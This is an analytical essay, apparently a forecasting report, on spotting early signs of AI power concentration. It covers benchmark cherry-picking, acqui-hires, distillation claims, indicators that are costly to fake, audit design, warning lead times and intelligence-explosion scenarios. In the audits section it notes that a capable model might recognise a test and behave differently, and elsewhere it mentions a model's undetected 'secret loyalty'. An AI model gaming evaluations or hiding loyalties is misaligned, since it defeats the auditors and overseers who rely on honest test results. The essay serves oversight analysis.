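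Some companies tested many private versions of their models and published only the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. It found none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, a provider with 27 private versions then published one model, which entered the ranking in second place.

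The size of the advantage is uncertain. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that choosing the best of 20 simulated versions adds about 50 points, but a summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for only 10 versions. These figures can't both be right for the same spread of abilities. The researchers ran only a small experiment on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them, and two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

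Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped. It calculated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. The programmer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply from Arena had not addressed the main complaint, that companies could test dozens of versions and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

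The two estimates measure different things. Arena's 11 points are the gain from luck when a company chooses its top scorer. Fresh votes remove that gain but not a real difference in how well a version pleases Arena's voters. Arena sees no reason why they should, since a good benchmark ought to help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues answer that a version can please Arena's voters without being better at anything else. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena notes that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and no human voters.

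Even the lower estimate, an 11-point advantage, could have changed the order of the top three companies on Arena in March 2026, when they were within 9 points of one another. Private testing also mostly favoured large companies with closed models, which would make the open-weight lag look longer. Tuning open-weight models to public benchmarks has the opposite effect, but a forecaster can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

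Most of the study's first authors worked for Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena and had complained about how rarely the site showed them. They disclose this in the paper.

### Kimi K3's chosen benchmarks

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after the announcement.

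Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested cyber skills or serious mathematics. Outside testers soon tested the model on both. Epoch AI found that Kimi K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

On 23 July, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave each model 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, compared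 with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

Other outside results were much closer to Moonshot's. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the model third on its index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparable to Opus 4.8. Arena's voters ranked it first for building web pages. The estimated lag also depends on the choice of index, even when nobody is cheating. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's.

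Moonshot AI seems to have reported its scores fairly honestly. In its fuller results, *Kimi K3* gives the model's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, as 67.5 with the company's own agent software and 67.3 with standard software. The footnotes disclose that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 35% of the tasks on another coding test, which Kimi K3 won 42 to 35. So the misleading impression came mostly from the choice of tests. The fuller table adds a test of long documents but still has no dedicated cyber benchmark.

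A missing result can be evidence of a weak one. If a developer would publish a strong cyber score with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.1, it is three times as likely to publish nothing after a weak score (0.9) as after a strong one (0.3). That inference fails if developers leave out cyber tests for other reasons. Z.ai reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI found that it was probably the best open-weight model in that field when it came out.

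### Disclosing only some of the figures

Figures from inside a company are harder to check than benchmark scores, because outsiders usually can't repeat the measurement. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research is one such figure. The company chose the definition, used its own models to make the ratings, and can decide whether to publish the next estimate.

The same figure can appeal to one audience and worry another. A high automation rate may attract investors and alarm regulators, so a forecaster often can't tell whether the company would want to overstate or understate it. Incentives can also reverse. Developers used to want high cyber scores, but in October Moonshot advertised a lower one. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar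 version trained without the safety measures. Nobody outside the company had verified either number. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before, so Moonshot had a regulatory reason to show restraint.

A company can severely weaken evidence by selecting which figures to publish, even when every published figure is true. Suppose it keeps five independent internal measures and publishes only the most reassuring one. Each measure has a 0.8 probability of looking reassuring under diffusion and 0.2 under concentration. The chance that at least one looks reassuring is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, under concentration and almost 100% under diffusion. A reassuring published figure is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under diffusion as under concentration, compared with 4 times for a single measure published without selection.

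A company could mostly solve this problem by committing in advance to a definition and a publication date. The forecaster would then know which figure to expect, and she could learn something if the company missed the date.

### Control without an acquisition

A company can also gain control of a rival while ownership records barely show it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two co-founders of the start-up Inflection AI and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection continued to exist and turned to business customers. A count of independent AI companies would not have changed, although the team that had built Inflection's models now worked for Microsoft.

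Competition authorities disagreed about what they could do. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired a team with its know-how as well as a licence. It then cleared the deal, finding no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also considered it a merger, but had no power to review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped its examination after the EU's highest court limited the Commission's power to review deals below the usual turnover thresholds. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly investigated whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review.

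Larger deals have since taken a similar form. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a designer of rival AI chips, and hired its founder and other senior staff, for a reported $20 billion. Groq kept its name and its cloud business.

Such a deal can have an innocent explanation, since the start-up may be running out of money and hiring its staff is faster than buying the company. To see whether control has moved, a forecaster should look at where the researchers work, whether the start-up still trains its own frontier models or designs its own chips, and whose computing power it uses.

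### Interested witnesses

Much of the evidence on distillation comes from companies that compete with the accused. TechInformed notes that Anthropic used its February accusation to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hurt the companies it accused. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) says Anthropic had consistently supported such controls. Anthropic therefore had a motive to make the accusation, but it didn't invent its policy to suit the accusation.

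Moonshot, the accused company, also has motives to deny the claims, because it wants to sell shares and keep its access to computing power, and an admission would endanger both. American officials made similar claims about Kimi K3 in July, and several researchers replied that the evidence was missing (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Policy was also at stake. Fortune (2026) suggested that the model's success might persuade Washington to loosen controls on American developers, or encourage those who want to hold back Chinese ones.

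A motive affects how likely someone is to make a claim, but it doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Suppose a company would report large-scale distillation with probability 0.9 if it had happened. A company with nothing to gain might report it mistakenly with probability 0.1, so its report would be 9 times as likely if distillation had happened as if it hadn't. A company that stands to gain might be readier to read suspicious traffic as an attack, so the probability of a false report rises to 0.3 and the ratio falls to 3. Its report would still be evidence of distillation, and would lose all its value only if the company were equally likely to make it either way.

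Moonshot's denial of distillation is almost no evidence either way. If the company would deny it with probability 0.95 when guilty and 0.99 when innocent, a denial is only 1.04 times as likely if it is innocent. An admission would be much stronger evidence. Even if a guilty company would confess only 4% of the time, an innocent one might do so 0.1% of the time, which would make an admission 40 times as likely from a guilty company.

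Smaller admissions against interest are more common. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 scored 72.9 on its in-house coding benchmark, below Fable 5's 76.9. OpenAI, which hides its models' reasoning to hinder distillers, published an experiment in which hidden reasoning helped less than one might expect. Both findings are more believable than they would be from a competitor. Arena also made a partial concession by promising to mark some scores as provisional.

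Some apparent admissions benefit the organisation that makes them. A company that announces its model is too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable it is. The forecaster should ask what the company would have gained by staying silent.

Anthropic gave specific numbers of accounts and exchanges, which makes its accusation easier to test than a general complaint. Google also reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. But Google competes with the same developers, so its report is weaker support for Anthropic's accusation than a neutral party's would be. The Tübingen group's findings are more independent.

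### Which indicators are expensive to fake?

How often an organisation fakes an indicator probably depends on how much money or effort that takes. The table compares ways to make AI power look less concentrated than it is.

| Indicator | A way to distort it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Write a misleading one | Almost nothing unless someone exposes it |
| Scores the developer chooses | Train for popular tests and omit the rest | Low |
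| Private tests by outsiders | Train on similar tasks, or submit a special version | Moderate |
| Number of independent companies | License technology and hire staff instead of buying the company | High, but the buyer gets what it paid for |
| Chip shipments | Buy through intermediaries in several countries | High, and total sales still appear in suppliers' accounts |
| Construction and power use | Spread the chips over many smaller sites under other names | Very high, and slow |

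A company can hide a bad test result far more easily than a large computing cluster. A hundred thousand H100-class chips, with their cooling, need well over 100 megawatts. To hide them, a company would have to conceal buildings, transformers and grid connections from satellites, neighbours and the electricity supplier.

Physical evidence such as a power reading doesn't show which company is renting the chips, or whether it is using them to serve customers or do secret research. Companies can exaggerate their capacity more easily than they can hide it, because they can announce sites they never build. Forecasters should therefore count finished buildings rather than announced ones.

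An indicator that is hard to fake can be more informative than one that has a higher ratio before faking is taken into account. Suppose the power data look good with probability 0.8 under diffusion and 0.4 under concentration, a ratio of only 2 without faking. If an actor can fake them 5% of the times they would look bad, the second probability rises to 0.43 and the ratio falls to 1.9. The ratio for the easily faked sign in the earlier example fell from 4 to 1.33.

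### Audits, surprise tests and insiders

Independent tests make easily faked signs more useful. If auditors catch half the fakes in that example, undetected fakes appear in only a quarter of the cases where the real sign would be missing. The probability of seeing the sign under concentration then falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the likelihood ratio recovers from 1.33 to 2. Each fake the auditors catch is also strong evidence of concentration.

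Open-weight models are the easiest to audit. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. The model's weak score on the private PortBench test is therefore less likely to be due to a fault in that setup. When the institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights. The hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few cyber tests, and they based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on one benchmark.

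Auditors of closed models need the company's help. AISI and CAISI tested American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. A company that grants such access can also withdraw it, limit what auditors see or redact their report. CAISI is also part of the American government, which has a stake in how America compares with China, and working with a British institute reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

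Companies find it harder to prepare for tests they don't expect. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions. Researchers found higher emissions when they tested the cars on ordinary roads. Testers of AI models could buy access anonymously, on unannounced dates, and use new questions each time, because a developer that runs its own API can keep every question it receives. But they can't buy access to a model that the company keeps to itself, and a capable model might recognise a test even if its developer didn't design it to.

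Employees can reveal things that auditors never see. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers of frontier models from punishing staff responsible for managing safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. The law might not protect an engineer who discovers that an executive has given a politician private use of a model. Employees can also be wrong or have grievances, and many own shares that could lose value if they speak out.

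A secret is also more likely to be reported when more people know it. If 20 people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If AI has taken over most of the work and only three people know, the chance is 14%.

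## How much usable warning does an indicator give?

A forecaster could have an accurate indicator that is hard to fake, and still learn from it too late. Lead time is the time from an indicator's first visible change to the point after which a response no longer works. Some of it passes before anyone publishes the change, some while observers check that it isn't noise, and some while a response takes effect. What remains is the usable warning:

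Usable warning = lead time − publication delay − confirmation time − response time

Suppose satellite images show a huge data centre 24 months before its owner could use it to gain an irreversible lead. Analysts need 2 months to publish and 3 to confirm who will use the chips, and a government needs 12 to bring new rules into force. That leaves 24 − 2 − 3 − 12 = 7 months of usable warning. Now suppose the lag between leaders and followers starts to widen only 9 months before the same point. Publication takes 1 month, confirmation 6 and the response 12, so the usable warning is 9 − 1 − 6 − 12 = −10 months, which means the rules would take effect ten months too late.

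Better measurement would not make the second indicator's warning usable without a faster response. The indicator gives 9 months of lead time and the response takes 12, so the response would be three months late even if the indicator were published and confirmed instantly.

These lead times are invented, and real ones would be uncertain. If the data centre's lead time were equally likely to be 12, 24 or 36 months, the average usable warning would still be 7 months, but the warning would have a one-in-three chance of coming 5 months too late. A forecaster should therefore estimate both the average usable warning and the chance that a warning comes in time.

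### What banking supervisors require

Economists have worked on this problem for decades. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed watching several economic measures, such as exports, that behave unusually before a currency crisis. When a measure crosses its threshold, it counts as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. Researchers later applied the same approach to banking crises.

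A low threshold produces many false alarms and a high one misses many crises, so Kaminsky and colleagues chose thresholds that balance the two. One way to compare thresholds is the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of ordinary months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one. Suppose a country has 300 months of data, and 60 of them fall within the 24 months before a crisis. The indicator gives a signal in 24 of those 60 months (40%) and in 24 of the other 240 (10%). The noise-to-signal ratio is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. Its inverse is the likelihood ratio, 4, so a signal raises the probability of a crisis within two years from 20% to 50%.

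Choosing the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio can be a mistake. A stricter threshold might give a signal in only 6 of the 60 pre-crisis months and 2 of the other months. Its ratio would be excellent, at 0.08, but it would give no signal in 90% of the months when a warning would have been useful. Researchers therefore often require an indicator to catch at least two-thirds of crises.

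Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that a system of this kind did fairly well at anticipating some of the crises of 1997 and 1998. But the system also had a high rate of false alarms and couldn't predict exactly when a crisis would come, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*. A 24-month window hides this imprecise timing, because a signal one month before the crisis counts as much as one 23 months before.

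In the introduction to their draft paper *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) ask that an early warning indicator (EWI) give a signal at least one and a half to two years before a crisis. Supervisors need that long because statistics come out late, officials watch a trend for a while before they act on it, and banks get a year to comply when told to hold more capital. In their tests, however, Drehmann and Juselius accept one year. They also set a limit of five years, because booms are popular and a warning that comes too early loses political support. They want the signal to be steady as well, since officials will hesitate to act on one that keeps switching on and off.

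One study tested four indicators on 27 economies and 25 crises. It measured accuracy as the probability that an indicator is higher in a random pre-crisis quarter than in a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Indicator | Accuracy for a crisis within five years | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.93 | About 0.8 throughout the five years |
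| Debt service ratio | 0.91 | Best in the last year, weaker further ahead |
| Property price gap | 0.80 | Best two to three years ahead, then fades |
| GDP growth | 0.75 | Little better than guessing in most single quarters |

*Early warning indicators of banking crises* defines the credit-to-GDP gap as the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and that ratio's long-term trend. The debt service ratio is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. The published version of the paper, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), confirms that the credit-to-GDP gap works best at long horizons and the debt service ratio at short ones.

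The debt service ratio is most accurate in the final quarter before a crisis, when its accuracy is close to 0.9. But a supervisor who needs a year to make banks build up capital is by then at least nine months late. The credit-to-GDP gap is less accurate in that quarter but gives a usable signal years earlier. Someone choosing AI indicators by accuracy alone could likewise pick ones that signal too late to act on.

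GDP growth looks like a fairly good predictor of crises when any crisis in the next five years counts as a success, but Drehmann and Juselius found that almost all of this apparent accuracy came from the long window. An AI indicator that "predicts concentration by 2035" could look good for the same reason.

A successful response can also make a good indicator look unreliable. If supervisors act on a signal and prevent the crisis, the signal will look like a false alarm in the record. Drehmann and Juselius cite an earlier argument that this loss of predictive power would be no reason to stop using the indicator.

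### How nuclear inspectors set deadlines

Banking researchers can measure lead times because they have a record of crises. No such record exists for AI power concentration, so nuclear safeguards are a closer comparison, since their deadline for detection is based on engineering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check whether a state has diverted material to make a bomb.

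The agency starts with a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. It then estimates the conversion time, how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. This is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds or unused mixtures, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

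*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that the detection deadline should be about equal to the conversion time, though inspectors may take longer in a state where they have found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Inspectors therefore have to check plutonium metal far more often than low-enriched uranium, even if they trust the owner equally.

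The conversion times are based on the assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. This is deliberately pessimistic, because inspectors can't rule out a secret workshop. Even so, the rule leaves little time for a response. If inspectors detect a diversion just before the deadline, the state will have almost finished the metal parts, and other governments will have only the time it takes to assemble the weapon. Critics also doubt that the agency can meet its deadlines even at the relatively few sites that handle such material in bulk.

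To apply this method to AI, someone would have to define a significant quantity, such as a capability lead large enough to let its owner escape existing checks, and estimate how long a developer would need to get from each visible stage to that lead. Nobody has convincingly defined such a quantity. The time needed depends mostly on how fast AI can speed up its own development.

### How fast could the situation change?

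*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines a software-driven acceleration, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It needs no new chips. A company can use each improved model to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes years to reach a data centre.

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the returns to research effort, which compares how fast the automated workforce grows with how fast new ideas become harder to find. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because ideas then become harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would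 rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

Most of that change would come late. In the simplest model with a constant r above 1, the time needed to make a year's progress at today's pace falls by the same amount every month. To fall from 12 months to 1.2 over 18 months, it has to drop by 0.6 months each month. The table compares such a leader with a follower that starts four months behind and continues at today's pace. It assumes that the leader releases each model immediately and that today's pace is 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index.

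| Months since full automation | Leader's pace | Gap in points | Published lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 5 | 4.0 months |
| 10 | 2× | 9 | 4.8 months |
| 15 | 4× | 20 | 6.5 months |
| 18 | 10× | 37 | 7.9 months |

The published lag barely changes for the first ten months. It takes until month 16 to grow by three months, the smallest change a forecaster could reasonably distinguish from noise. If confirming the change takes another six months, the forecaster won't be sure until month 22, four months after the leader's pace has reached ten times its starting level. The gap in points gives a much earlier warning because it nearly doubles by month 10.

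The most serious published doubt about such a fast acceleration concerns computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research compute and thinking, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so an acceleration could continue without more chips. Its alternative model accounts for frontier experiments needing more and more compute. The estimate is then about zero, which means extra thinking would achieve little without extra chips.

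We can't yet tell from the data which model is right. Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments can sometimes predict what will work at large scale, in which case the limit would matter less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model but leaves the role of compute in experiments to future research.

Other factors could also slow the acceleration. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and AI may run out of useful training data in fields where real-world feedback is slow. A large training run can take three months or more, no matter how many researchers are waiting for the result. Chan and colleagues judge that today's productivity gains are still too small to start the acceleration, though newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

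The uncertainty also includes faster progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* relied partly on interviews about how far software could improve before reaching a limit. In a comment on the analysis, one author calls those estimates especially speculative and accepts that a much wider range would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes. Forethought's Tom Davidson also worked on the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

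The dispute over compute affects which indicator to watch. If experiments need ever more chips, nobody can accelerate far without building data centres, and construction gives a long warning. If they don't, the first signs will appear inside a company that already has the chips it needs.

With these estimates, the forecaster can draw up a rough AI version of the nuclear conversion times. All the figures are guesses except the eight months in the third row, which is the time between a doubled pace and a tenfold one in the published estimate.

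| Stage a developer has reached | What remains | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Huge data centre under construction | Finish it, train models and pull ahead | Two years or more |
| Data centre running, people still leading most research | Automate the research and pull ahead | 9 to 18 months |
| Research automated and its pace doubled | Turn the faster pace into a large lead | 3 to 8 months |
| Private model far ahead of all others | Use it against networks or institutions | Days to weeks |

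An inspector following the nuclear rule would plan for the shorter time in each row. Annual reports might be enough for a building site. At a company whose research pace had doubled, a problem could begin and become irreversible between two half-yearly reports, so the inspector would need roughly monthly figures. In the last stage, almost no published indicator could help.

### How long does a response take?

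New laws take a long time to pass and enforce. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and legislators gave it final approval in May 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began only in August 2026, 26 months after approval and more than five years after the proposal. In the data-centre example, a response that took 26 months would come seven months too late, instead of with seven months to spare.

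Illinois has been somewhat quicker. It signed a law on AI audits in 2026, and the audits start in 2028, more than a year after the signing. An audit can also only find a problem, which somebody then has to correct.

A company acting on its own service can move faster. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation on 23 February 2026. Just over seven and a half months later, on 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that the company's new safeguards were working. The full response took longer than this, because Anthropic had to detect the campaigns before it could accuse anyone.

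Governments can respond within days, but only when they already have the legal power. The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5 came three days after the model's release, and Anthropic had to obey at once. With a response that fast, even the widening lag in the opening example would leave about two months of usable warning (9 − 1 − 6 = 2). But the order relied on export controls, which wouldn't help against an executive who secretly gives an American politician a private model.

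The same indicator can therefore be useful for one response and useless for another. A forecaster should specify the response before calculating how much warning the indicator gives, and check that the deadline fits that response. A limit on chip sales, for example, has to take effect before the chips arrive, perhaps a year before the deadline for auditing the finished model.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

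Economists call an indicator leading if it changes before the event of interest, coincident if it changes at the same time, and lagging if it changes afterwards. Here the event is one or a few developers pulling away from everyone else.

| Indicator | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Leading | A developer needs the chips before it can use them |
| One company's revenue growing much faster | Leading | Revenue pays for next year's chips |
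| Leaders blocking distillation | Leading | Followers can use stored transcripts for months |
| Each developer's share of computing power | Leading | More chips allow more research, but estimates appear late |
| Pace of research at each leading company | Leading, then coincident | A faster pace takes time to become a large lead |
| Gap between internal and public models | Coincident | It measures part of the lead directly |
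| Gap in points between leaders and followers | Coincident | It grows as soon as the leaders release a better model |
| Open-weight capability lag | Lagging | It depends on when leaders passed a score that followers have only just reached |
| Fewer changes of lead | Lagging | A year without a change takes a year to observe |
| Courts or elections no longer constrain the leader | Lagging | The leader already has the power |

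A leading indicator doesn't necessarily give much usable warning. The latest estimates of developers' shares of computing power, for example, are for December 2025, so a sudden shift in early 2026 would still have been missing from them a year later. That delay could use up most of the indicator's lead time.

A lagging indicator can still leave time to act, as the widening lag does in the opening example, because an actor can pull ahead before it escapes every check. It also helps test whether an earlier forecast was right. The indicators that change earliest tend to be less diagnostic. Construction, for example, is common in all four scenarios.

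The pace of research inside each company may best combine timeliness with diagnostic value. It changes fairly early and can help distinguish a single leader from a closed group, but outsiders rarely see it. Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They propose that companies give standard reports to governments and independent auditors, including how much of the research AI does and how quickly algorithms improve. Regular reports would shorten the publication delay and make companies easier to compare, which would also speed up confirmation.

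### How faster progress uses up the warning

Lead times can shrink while the delays stay the same. The 24 months in the data-centre example might consist of 15 months of construction and 9 months in which the developer uses the finished site to pull ahead. Faster AI progress shortens the second part but probably does little to the first, because concrete and transformers don't depend much on software. If AI progress becomes k times faster and the delays still add up to 17 months, then

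Usable warning = 15 + 9/k − 17

At today's pace (k = 1), this gives the original seven months of warning. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, the speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic's models, less than three months remain. At 4.5 times as fast, no time remains, and at ten times, the response is about a month late. The warning would shrink even though the satellite images were as clear as before and analysts published them just as quickly.

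As AI progress speeds up, indicators of research automation lose their value sooner than indicators whose lead time depends partly on construction. Suppose a rise in one company's research pace appears 20 months before the point of no return. If publication takes 1 month, confirmation 3 months and response 12 months, the usable warning is 4 months. If AI progress doubles in speed and these delays stay the same, the lead time falls to 10 months and the response is completed 6 months too late.

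Some delays might shrink too. A faster change takes less time to stand out from noise, and AI could help officials draft rules or analyse reports. But much of the response time goes to consultations, court challenges and audits, which involve people who need time to read and argue. In the research example, the delays would have to fall from 16 months to less than 10 to leave any warning.

Construction may also give no warning of a software-driven acceleration, because the developer might not need to build anything. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert-level research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's existing computing power would be enough to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

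## When should anyone act if the clearest evidence may come too late?

A government that waits for proof that one developer is pulling ahead of the others may act too late for any response to work. If it acts on the first hint, it will often restrict companies unnecessarily. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but know too little about the harm to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

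The dilemma is worse for AI power concentration. Most technologies become hard to control because people build businesses and habits around them. Here the harm is a loss of control, so the people who would correct the mistake may no longer be able to. Even then, the evidence might not become clear, since a model's secret loyalty could go undetected permanently. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than Collingridge's version suggests, and points to another version that emphasizes uncertainty more than timing.

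Early signs are also hard to read because they arrive among many others that point elsewhere. Before Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, US intelligence knew that the base was a possible target. But according to the History News Network article *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other reports suggested Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Wohlstetter's history, *Pearl Harbor*, distinguishes the clues to the real attack, which it calls signals, from this noise. Several agencies held some of the clues, but bureaucracy delayed some, secrecy rules held back others, and nobody at the centre put them together.

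Evidence about AI is scattered too. A developer knows how fast its research is going, a cloud company knows how many chips the developer rents, and a military customer knows what it has ordered. Some of this evidence is also secret. For example, Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on Anthropic's pace.

The foreword to Wohlstetter's book warns against "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". American planners struggled to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't win. Someone watching for an AI-enabled coup might similarly overlook a company like the fictional Apex AI, which gains control through a seat on a government council.

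### When nothing has happened yet

If courts still enforce their rulings against every AI company, that is almost no evidence against an emerging single leader. A failure of the courts is a late indicator, so we wouldn't expect to see one yet even if a single leader were emerging. If the probability of having seen a failure by now is 0.02 under a single leader and 0.01 under independent diffusion, the probabilities of not having seen one are 0.98 and 0.99, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 in favor of diffusion.

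In general, if a is the probability that an indicator would be visible by now under diffusion and b the probability under a single leader,

Ratio for its absence = (1 − a) / (1 − b)

The same absence can become informative later. If the indicator would be visible in ten years with probability 0.7 under a single leader and 0.05 under diffusion, not seeing it by then would favour diffusion by a factor of 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2.

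The absence of an early indicator can be useful before the clearest evidence arrives. The forecaster estimated the probability that one company's research pace would double while its rivals' did not at 0.6 under a single leader and 0.1 under a closed group. If a reliable study of all the leading companies found no such doubling, that would favour a closed group over a single leader by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Without such a study, the lack of a reported doubling would not justify this update.

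Silence can itself be a warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst deciding whether to raise the alarm or wait, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. It shows that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. In an invented example, the probability of hearing nothing from a fleet for two weeks might be 0.9 if it is sailing to attack and 0.3 if it is on ordinary duties. Two weeks of silence would then triple the odds that it is sailing to attack.

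### How likely does the harm have to be?

A government needs less certainty to act than a court needs to convict. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss that a response would prevent, and C the cost of the response, in the same units as the loss. Without the response, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × L × (1 − s), plus the cost C. The response is worthwhile if it makes the total smaller, which happens when

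p × L × s > C

For example, suppose the harm has a 2% probability and would cause a loss of 100, and a response costing 1 would prevent 30% of that loss. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 100 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is less than the cost, so the government shouldn't act.

Now suppose the government makes one observation with a likelihood ratio of 3. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm rise from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of about 5.8%. The expected benefit of acting is now 1.7, so the government should act, even though there is a 94% chance that no harm would occur if it did nothing.

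The response is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds C / (L × s), or 3.3%. If the probability starts at 2%, any observation with a likelihood ratio above 1.7 is enough to justify responding. If the government waited until the harm was more likely than not, it would need evidence with a ratio above 49. *Probabilistic Warnings* makes a similar point about 1941, when each possible attack was fairly unlikely but the consequences were large enough to make a warning valuable.

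The rule's weak point is L, the loss from a permanent concentration of power, because nobody can measure it. If an official sets L at 10,000 instead of 100, the same response is worthwhile at a probability of 0.03%, and the rule would justify almost any restriction. A government that uses the rule should publish its numbers so that others can argue with them. It should also include the harm its response could do, measured on the same scale as L.

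That harm could be large, because some responses concentrate power themselves. To stop one company from getting too far ahead, a government might merge the leading developers into a single national project. The merger would remove the rivals that limit one another and give whoever runs the project the exclusive access that Forethought's researchers worry about. If the merger prevented 30% of the original loss but added one percentage point to the probability of someone seizing power, it would add 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected loss. The total harm would then be 2, more than the benefit of 1.7, so the government shouldn't merge the projects even after the warning.

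### Is it better to wait?

Waiting for more evidence may be better than acting now, even if acting now is better than never acting. Whether the government should wait depends on how much it will learn and whether it will still be able to respond.

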